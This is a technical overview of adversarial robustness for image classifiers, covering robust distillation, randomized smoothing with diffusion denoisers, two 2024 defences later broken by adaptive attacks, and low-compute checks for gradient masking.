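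The winning combinations came from a large search that tuned settings separately for each one, which a small group can't repeat for its own data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* suggests first training only the last layer of each candidate, since those scores predicted the ranking after full fine-tuning better than five-round runs did. Rankings from other people's datasets are less reliable, because John and Behmanush (2026) found in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* that the robustness of fine-tuned models varied with both the dataset and the number of images.

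Some models need no labelled images of the new task. CLIP matches pictures with captions, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes fine-tuning CLIP on attacked web images paired with their captions. The fine-tuned model had 35.61% robust accuracy, averaged over the test datasets and three attacks (two ten-step attacks and AutoAttack). Extra penalties raised the average to 38.39%. Accuracy under AutoAttack alone is probably lower, since AutoAttack is usually the strongest of the three.

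### Teaching a small network

A fine-tuned network is as large as the original, so it may be too slow for a phone. Knowledge distillation trains a small student network to reproduce the class probabilities of a large teacher. (Dataset distillation is a different technique.) In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether a student also inherits robustness, mostly with MobileNetV2 as the student. MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million weights and needs about 1.4% of the operations of their largest teacher, a WideResNet-34.

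On clean CIFAR-10 images alone, the answer depended on the teacher. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracies | Student's accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | 85.6% / 21.69% |
| WideResNet-34, PGD training | 84.41% / 45.75% | 92.49% / 5.46% |

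The last student beat its teacher by eight points on clean images but lost nearly all the robustness. This is probably because a wide, adversarially trained network fits its training images almost perfectly, so its predictions on them are close to the true labels, and training a student to copy them is more or less ordinary training. The ResNet-18 fits its training images less closely, so its predictions probably carry more information about how it processes the images.

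Mixing in the true labels had the same effect. Giving them just 5% of the weight in the loss raised the clean accuracy of the ResNet-18's student to 91.58% and lowered its robust accuracy to 9.65%.

Adversarially robust distillation, or ARD, attacks the student during training. If $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the class probabilities of teacher and student, and $D$ again measures how far apart two such lists are, the main term of the loss is

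$$D\big(T(x),\, S(x+\delta)\big),$$

where PGD chooses δ to fool the student. The teacher sees only the clean picture. The term resembles the second one in TRADES, with the teacher's clean answer in place of the student's own. The program can store the teacher's answers in advance, so a large teacher adds little to the compute.

| Training of MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
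|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% | 41.1 |
| Distillation on clean images | 85.6% | 21.69% | 5.1 |
| ARD | 82.63% | 50.42% | 41.1 |
| ARD with the free method, m = 4 | 83.51% | 37.07% | 5.2 |

All three students in this table had the TRADES teacher. ARD improved on PGD training by two points in clean accuracy and 3.5 in robust accuracy, but it took just as long, not counting the time to train the teacher. Combining ARD with the free method made it eight times faster but lowered its robust accuracy by 13 points. The free method without a teacher still did much worse, at 23.13%. On CIFAR-100, distillation on clean images gave the student 1.30% robust accuracy, while ARD reached 27.64%, nearly five points more than PGD training.

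Goldblum and colleagues also attacked the ARD student with 1,000 steps of PGD, which lowered its score only to 49.98%, but they did not use AutoAttack. ARD is mainly a way to get a better small network for the same training compute, and the small network saves compute each time someone uses it.

### A guarantee from random noise

All these scores are only upper bounds. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, and it works with any classifier $f$. In place of $f$'s answer for a picture, the smoothed classifier gives the answer that $f$ would most often give if someone added fresh random noise to the picture many times:

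$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large an attack this withstands. If the most common answer has probability at least $p > 1/2$, then $g$ keeps giving it for every change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

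where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attack moves the whole cloud by the length of the change. We know only that $f$ classifies a share $p$ of the original cloud correctly. The worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, with the right answer on the image's side and a wrong answer beyond. Along the attack's direction, the cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. Any shorter move leaves more than half the cloud on the correct side, so the majority answer stays right. Since such an $f$ could exist, $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

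For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. This radius can't be compared directly with 8/255, or 0.031, because it limits the length of the whole change to the image rather than the change to each colour value. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε has a length of $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55ε, so a radius of 0.64 covers such an attack only up to about 2.9/255 per value. To cover 8/255, the radius would have to be 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the classifier would have to label more than 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a radius of 0.64 covers only 0.4/255 per value.

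Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.9. Even if they all agree, the bound is only $0.001^{1/100000}$, or about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

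An ordinary network is bad at classifying noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to every training image. This takes no more passes than ordinary training. Their ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

The compute is needed later, when pictures are certified. Certifying one picture on an RTX 2080 Ti took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, so certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take about 42 hours. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies of each picture. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture and abstained on 12% of the pictures.

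### Borrowing the denoiser too

Noise training rules out most ready-made classifiers. An earlier method, denoised smoothing, solved this by cleaning each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier saw it, but someone had to train the denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that diffusion models, already in wide use for generating pictures, are trained to do this very job. Their procedure for each noisy copy has three steps:

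1. Add noise of strength σ to the picture.
2. Find the stage $t$ of the diffusion process with the same proportion of noise, scale the noisy picture to match, and let the diffusion model estimate the clean picture in a single pass.
3. Classify the estimate with an ordinary network.

A diffusion model at stage $t$ expects a picture multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ plus noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$. The right stage is therefore the one where

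$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t} = \sigma^2.$$

Cohen's formula then converts the votes over many noisy copies into a radius, since the theorem holds for any $f$. A single denoising pass also works better than the usual gradual process, which adds fresh noise at every step and tends to introduce details that belong to another class.

On ImageNet the certified accuracies were:

| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Borrowed diffusion model |
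|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a column. With the noise used for a radius of 0.5, the borrowed models had 82.8% clean accuracy, but this fell to 60.0% with the noise needed for radii of 2.0 and above. Carlini and colleagues write that they beat earlier methods up to a radius of 2, though their own results slightly contradict this. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after denoising and reports higher certified accuracy than eight earlier methods.

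For CIFAR-10 they also measured how much the classifier's outside data contributed. ViT is a large network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, while the WideResNet had seen only CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Equivalent per colour value | ViT | ViT, fine-tuned | WideResNet | WideResNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 76.7% | 79.3% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 55.7% | 63.8% |
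| 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 45.3% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 32.1% | 35.5% | 26.1% | 36.4% |

A little fine-tuning on denoised CIFAR-10 images closed most of the gap between the two networks, so the outside data are useful but not essential.

At a radius of 0.5, the fine-tuned ViT's 65.5% is a proven lower bound. It is close to the 69.0% that Losch and colleagues measured under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network, so smoothing is competitive against attacks of that size. At a radius of 1.74, which covers the usual 8/255, certified accuracy would be below the 36.4% in the last row, and probably far below.

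"For free" refers only to training. The ImageNet system combines a diffusion model with 552 million weights and a classifier with 305 million, and other people paid to train both. Certification also takes a lot of compute. On an A100, the CIFAR-10 system handles 825 noisy copies per second, so certifying one picture with 100,000 copies takes two minutes, and the whole test set takes two weeks. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per picture and certified only 1,000 pictures. They report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Even if that is the time for a whole batch, each picture takes about eight minutes.

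Everyday use needs fewer copies, but each prediction still takes many passes through both networks, while an adversarially trained network needs only one pass. The denoiser must also have been trained on images similar to those it cleans. A group working with X-rays or satellite images may not find a suitable diffusion model and, judging by the 30 hours needed for a CIFAR-10 generator, training one can take longer than the adversarial training it was meant to replace.

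## Cheap defences that passed standard tests and failed stronger ones

Randomized smoothing gives provable robustness, but each prediction takes many passes through the network. Two models from 2024 seemed to offer high robustness at 8/255 with quick predictions and little or no adversarial training. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed one as a serious defence, while the other's creators built it to show how AutoAttack can fail. Neither model had a proof, so their apparent robustness depended entirely on which attacks people ran against them.

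### Several resolutions and many votes

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from the observation that people never judge an object from a single still frame, because their eyes are always moving slightly. Their classifier receives several versions of each picture at once. For CIFAR-10, the program shrinks the picture to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges these copies again and stacks them with the original, so the network takes 12 colour channels as input instead of three. Each copy gets its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small changes in contrast and colour.

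The second idea is to combine the predictions of different layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple classifier to every layer of a ResNet-152. When they attacked the network's final answer, most of the classifiers on earlier layers still gave the right label. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on late ones, so an attacker would have to fool many layers at once to change the combined prediction.

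A plain average would be a poor way to count the votes, since one extreme score can decide it. Their voting rule, CrossMax, works like this:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives the class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, or the third-highest score if the predictors are layers of one network. The class with the highest result wins.

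Suppose an attacker has fooled the third of three predictors, so that their scores for "cat" and "truck" are (3, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 20). The average is 2 for "cat" and 7.3 for "truck", so averaging picks "truck". The first step of CrossMax changes the scores to (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and the second step leaves these scores unchanged. The median is then 0 for "cat" and −2 for "truck", so CrossMax picks "cat".

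Training takes little compute. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers and trained it on ordinary CIFAR images for a dozen or so rounds at a very low learning rate. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the robust accuracy they reported at 8/255:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 89.17% / 41.44% | 65.70% / 25.00% |
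| Several resolutions, layers vote | 87.14% / 53.12% | 65.71% / 46.29% |
| Three such voting models combined | 90.20% / 71.88% | 67.71% / 48.16% |
| The same, with brief FGSM training | 87.00% / 78.13% | 61.17% / 51.28% |

The best RobustBench scores at the time were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, so a brief fine-tuning run that used no attacks appeared to beat the CIFAR-100 record by more than five points.

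The CIFAR-10 scores in the table come from only 128 test images, so they are uncertain by about eight points either way. The paper also lists the accuracy left after each attack in the test. For the three combined models on CIFAR-100, without FGSM training, this was 37.32% instead of 48.16%. The higher figure seems to come from showing the attacked images to the model a second time. The model draws fresh noise for each prediction, so it sometimes classifies an image correctly after getting it wrong the first time. The lower figure matters more against an attacker who can try more than once, and it is below the record.

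### The dispute over what remains

In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported that they had broken the defence with standard adaptive techniques. They argued that its randomness and its method of combining votes, CrossMax, severely mask the gradients. CrossMax masks them because a median depends on only one or two predictors at a time. The gradient mostly does not reflect the others, and once the attacker makes progress against one predictor, a different one may determine the score. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) had already found that strong standard attacks greatly overestimate the robustness of ensembles.

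But the attack code contained an error, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original picture. Fort measured a total change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the original picture. Zhang and Tramèr had acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, soon after Fort found it.

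Fort also objected that they had attacked a small demonstration version of the model. He attacked a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20%, a result he called preliminary.

He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. At a lecture in 2024, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the model's wrong answers, taking a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues also found that changes of 8/255 can alter what people see. However, two pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence of how often this happens.

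The corrected version of the attack, published in February 2025, stayed within the budget. It lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Both sides were partly right. The defence keeps some robustness on CIFAR-100, where a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 1%. On CIFAR-10, its 11% is hardly better than the 10% such a classifier scores. Even Fort's figure of just over 20% on CIFAR-100 is below the 26.90% that a much smaller ResNet-18 reached with multi-step adversarial training and weight averaging in the *FastAT Benchmark*. All of these figures are upper bounds on robustness. The error changed the estimate of the defence's remaining robustness, but the corrected result still rules out near-record robustness.

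### A front end that hides the gradients

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser has a skip connection that adds its input to its output, so its layers only have to compute a correction to the image. Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on PGD images, for at most one round and with a learning rate of about one millionth.

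After so little training, the front end passes the picture on almost unchanged. This preserves clean accuracy, but it also means that the front end can hardly remove an attack. Gradient attacks nevertheless almost stopped working. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where all four models had 91% or 92% clean accuracy:

| Model | PGD, 50 steps | Square Attack | PGD that bypasses the front end |
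|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 1% | |
| Network with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ordinary networks | 2% | 76% | |
| Random choice of three networks with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The bypassing attack ignores the front end when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues did with rounding. Accuracy under this attack is almost zero, so the 88% and 89% reflect almost no real robustness.

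The table also shows how two weak defences can compensate for each other. The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Choosing one of three networks at random for each query stops Square Attack but not PGD. Square Attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that make the network's scores worse. When the network varies between queries, the scores may get worse because of the new network rather than the change to the image, so the attack can keep changes that don't help it.

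It is still unclear why the front end masks gradients so thoroughly. It has no non-differentiable steps such as rounding, and skip connections normally help gradients pass. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients and found that they neither vanished nor exploded. The recipe worked every time they tried it, on three datasets and several kinds of network.

### Why the randomized AutoAttack misses it

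Standard AutoAttack would expose a single network with a front end, because it includes Square Attack. If AutoAttack detects randomness, though, it prints a warning and suggests its randomized version, which uses only the improved PGD with different losses and averages 20 gradients at each step. Averaging removes the noise from switching between networks, but it can't help when each network's gradient is misleading, because the average will be misleading too.

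Boytsov and colleagues therefore added Square Attack to the randomized version, but the combination still overestimated robustness. Under it, their best ensembles, built from networks with no adversarial training of their own, kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet at 4/255. The best *RobustBench* scores they used for comparison were 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%. The bypassing attack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to 5% or less on each dataset.

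The gap grew when they started from classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255. The CIFAR-10 ensemble then had 94.4% accuracy on clean images and 90.8% under the same combination of attacks. When they attacked the classifier without its front end and ran the full model on the resulting images, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

The randomized version of AutoAttack works against randomness without masked gradients. Boytsov and colleagues also tested a defence that chose at random among three adversarially trained networks of different designs, without front ends. Plain PGD left 64% to 67% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average of the three networks under PGD. The randomized version fails when randomness and masked gradients occur together. This matters for *Ensemble everything everywhere* because its headline scores came from that version, without Square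 Attack.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) makes the common argument that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate an AutoAttack score because one of its attacks needs no gradients. This is reasonable for a model that always gives the same answer to the same picture, but not for a randomized model, and a model can be random by accident. Boytsov and colleagues point out that a network left in training mode keeps dropout on, which makes it behave like a random ensemble.

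### Checks a small group can run

A group doesn't need a cluster to find failures this large. The table estimates the compute needed to look for them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For comparison, a hundred epochs of ordinary training take 5 million passes.

| Check | What it can reveal | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM against ten-step PGD | Collapse after single-step training, or a badly configured attack | 11,000 |
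| PGD with 1,000 steps and five restarts | An attack that stopped too early | Up to 5 million |
| Five larger budgets, 50 steps each | Gradients that lead nowhere | Up to 250,000 |
| 100-step attack made on another network | Masked gradients, even in a randomized model | About 100,000 |
| Square Attack | Masked gradients in a model without randomness | Up to 5 million, forward only |
| Adaptive attack | Weaknesses of the particular defence | Varies, with days of human work |

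With 1,000 images, measured accuracy is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a drop from 90% to 18%, but not to rank two similar methods. Samples of this size are common. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports running AutoAttack on 1,024 images.

If a model keeps high accuracy under FGSM, which takes one step, but has almost none under PGD, which takes many, its training has probably collapsed. If FGSM does more damage than PGD, the likely cause is a faulty attack or masked gradients.

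The comparison can also show which models need a longer test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 ordinary pretrained networks with a small perturbation budget. One vision transformer withstood ten-step PGD on 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly, but 200 steps cut this to 8.4%. Another network lost only two points. To tell such cases apart early, Huang and colleagues measured how far each attack reduces the margin, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. If $L$ is the largest reduction that the gradient at the clean image predicts, and $D_1$ and $D_{10}$ are the actual reductions after one step and ten, the drift is

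$$\rho = \frac{D_{10} - D_1}{L}.$$

Suppose the margin is 3 and the gradient predicts a reduction of 2. If one step reduces the margin by 1.5 and ten steps reduce it by 2.5, the image survives with a margin of 0.5, but its drift is also 0.5. Ten steps reduced the margin by 1 more than a single step did, and further steps may reduce it more.

Median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy a network lost between 10 and 200 steps. Accuracy under ten steps was practically uncorrelated with that loss. Of the 42 networks, 17 lost at least 20 points. Running the long test on only the 11 networks with the largest drift would find 11 of these 17, while running it on the 11 with the highest ten-step accuracy would find five. The short tests took 2.15 GPU-hours in total and the long ones 41.03. Huang and colleagues did not focus on adversarially trained networks, so drift may be less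 informative for those.

A sound test adds attack steps until accuracy stops falling, but a plateau shows only that more steps of the same attack no longer help. Five restarts of 50 steps left the front-end network at 88% accuracy, and because the gradients were misleading, more steps would probably not have lowered it much.

Accuracy must fall to zero as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes to each pixel, because large enough changes can turn every picture into the same grey square. In Boytsov and colleagues' test, the accuracy of the front-end models stayed above zero even when the attacker could change each pixel value by the full range, so the attack had failed to find successful changes that certainly existed.

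Accuracy should also never rise as the attack's perturbation budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports accuracy that rose and fell for networks that read ballots. The networks were so confident that the computer's arithmetic rounded their gradients to exactly zero, and a modified version of Croce and Hein's scale-independent loss solved the problem.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows accuracy falling smoothly with more attack steps and larger perturbation budgets, and treats this as consistent with unmasked gradients. A partly masked model could produce similar curves, so this evidence is encouraging but weak, and the other checks are still necessary.

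Attacks that don't use the model's gradients should do less damage than PGD on a model that doesn't mask its gradients. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Boytsov and colleagues measured 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% under a version that estimates gradients from the output scores alone. On the front-end network, accuracy was lower under the version with estimated gradients, which is strong evidence of masking. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes a simpler test, which samples random points around a picture and looks for errors. PGD isn't working if this random search finds errors that PGD misses within the same budget.

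Transferred images are especially useful for testing randomized models, because the attacker makes them on a separate network without randomness. The best source is the same network without the defence. A group can also use a public robust model, but images that fail to transfer are only weak evidence that the defended model is robust.

An adaptive attack on the front end computed gradients without the component that hid them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has a checklist of common mistakes but warns that following it is neither necessary nor sufficient. It also mentions that the people who tested the 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A group that tests its own defence already has working code, so it can skip most of the rebuilding.

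To test the attack itself, the program should compare every final attacked image with the original and record the largest change. This takes almost no compute and would have caught the error in the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

*Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classifying it. One collapsed under adaptive attacks, but others, which rebuild more realistic pictures, lost only a little accuracy. Even these may partly mask their gradients, because at a perturbation size of 16/255 an attack using approximate gradients sometimes beat one using the true gradients.

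Language models may eventually do much of the work of breaking defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of 51 real defences, and the best agent broke 21% of them. One agent broke 75% of 24 simplified versions written for teaching. Those agents ran on models that are now long out of date, so current agents would probably do much better.

### Cheaper ways to run the tests

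The long PGD run is one of the checks that take the most compute, and much of that compute is often wasted. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, noticed that PGD with a fixed step size tends to cycle on images it can't break. The change to a colour value may alternate between +8/255 and +6/255 for hundreds of steps. If the whole perturbation exactly matches an earlier one, every later step will repeat, so the program can stop without changing the result.

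For a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this cut the total number of steps in a 1,000-step test from 5.97 million to 0.22 million, and robust accuracy was 59.61% either way. Four of five ImageNet models needed about 90% fewer steps, but the reduction was less than 2% for two CIFAR-100 models. The argument holds only if the same picture always gives the same gradient, so it doesn't work for randomized models.

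Other methods shorten AutoAttack. Its most effective part, the targeted attack, usually runs nine times on each image. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity get nearly the same result from one attack that starts with cross-entropy, takes a few steps to push the image away from an unlikely class, and then switches to the scale-independent loss. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, their attack reduced accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while the nine runs reduced it to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, their attack was five times as fast and left accuracy 0.12 points higher.

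In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a group with little compute shortened AutoAttack by cutting its gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and leaving out FAB. Their scores were about half a point higher than those on *RobustBench*, which is acceptable if everyone in a comparison uses the same shortened test.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use attacks that look for the smallest change to each image that fools the model. Sorting the images by the size of this change gives robust accuracy at every perturbation size from a single run, whereas AutoAttack needs a new run for each size. The user chooses a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, and can extend a short run later.

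They chose the mixes of attacks using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With the usual limit on the change to each colour value, the largest mix matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13, judged over the whole range of budgets. With a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, even the smallest mix did so on 12. The curves also show how much a model's rank can depend on the budget. Under the Euclidean limit, changing the budget moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places.

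However, all the attacks in these mixes use gradients. A group that replaces AutoAttack with one of these mixes should still run Square Attack separately, because it was the only part of AutoAttack that exposed the weakness of the single network with a front end.
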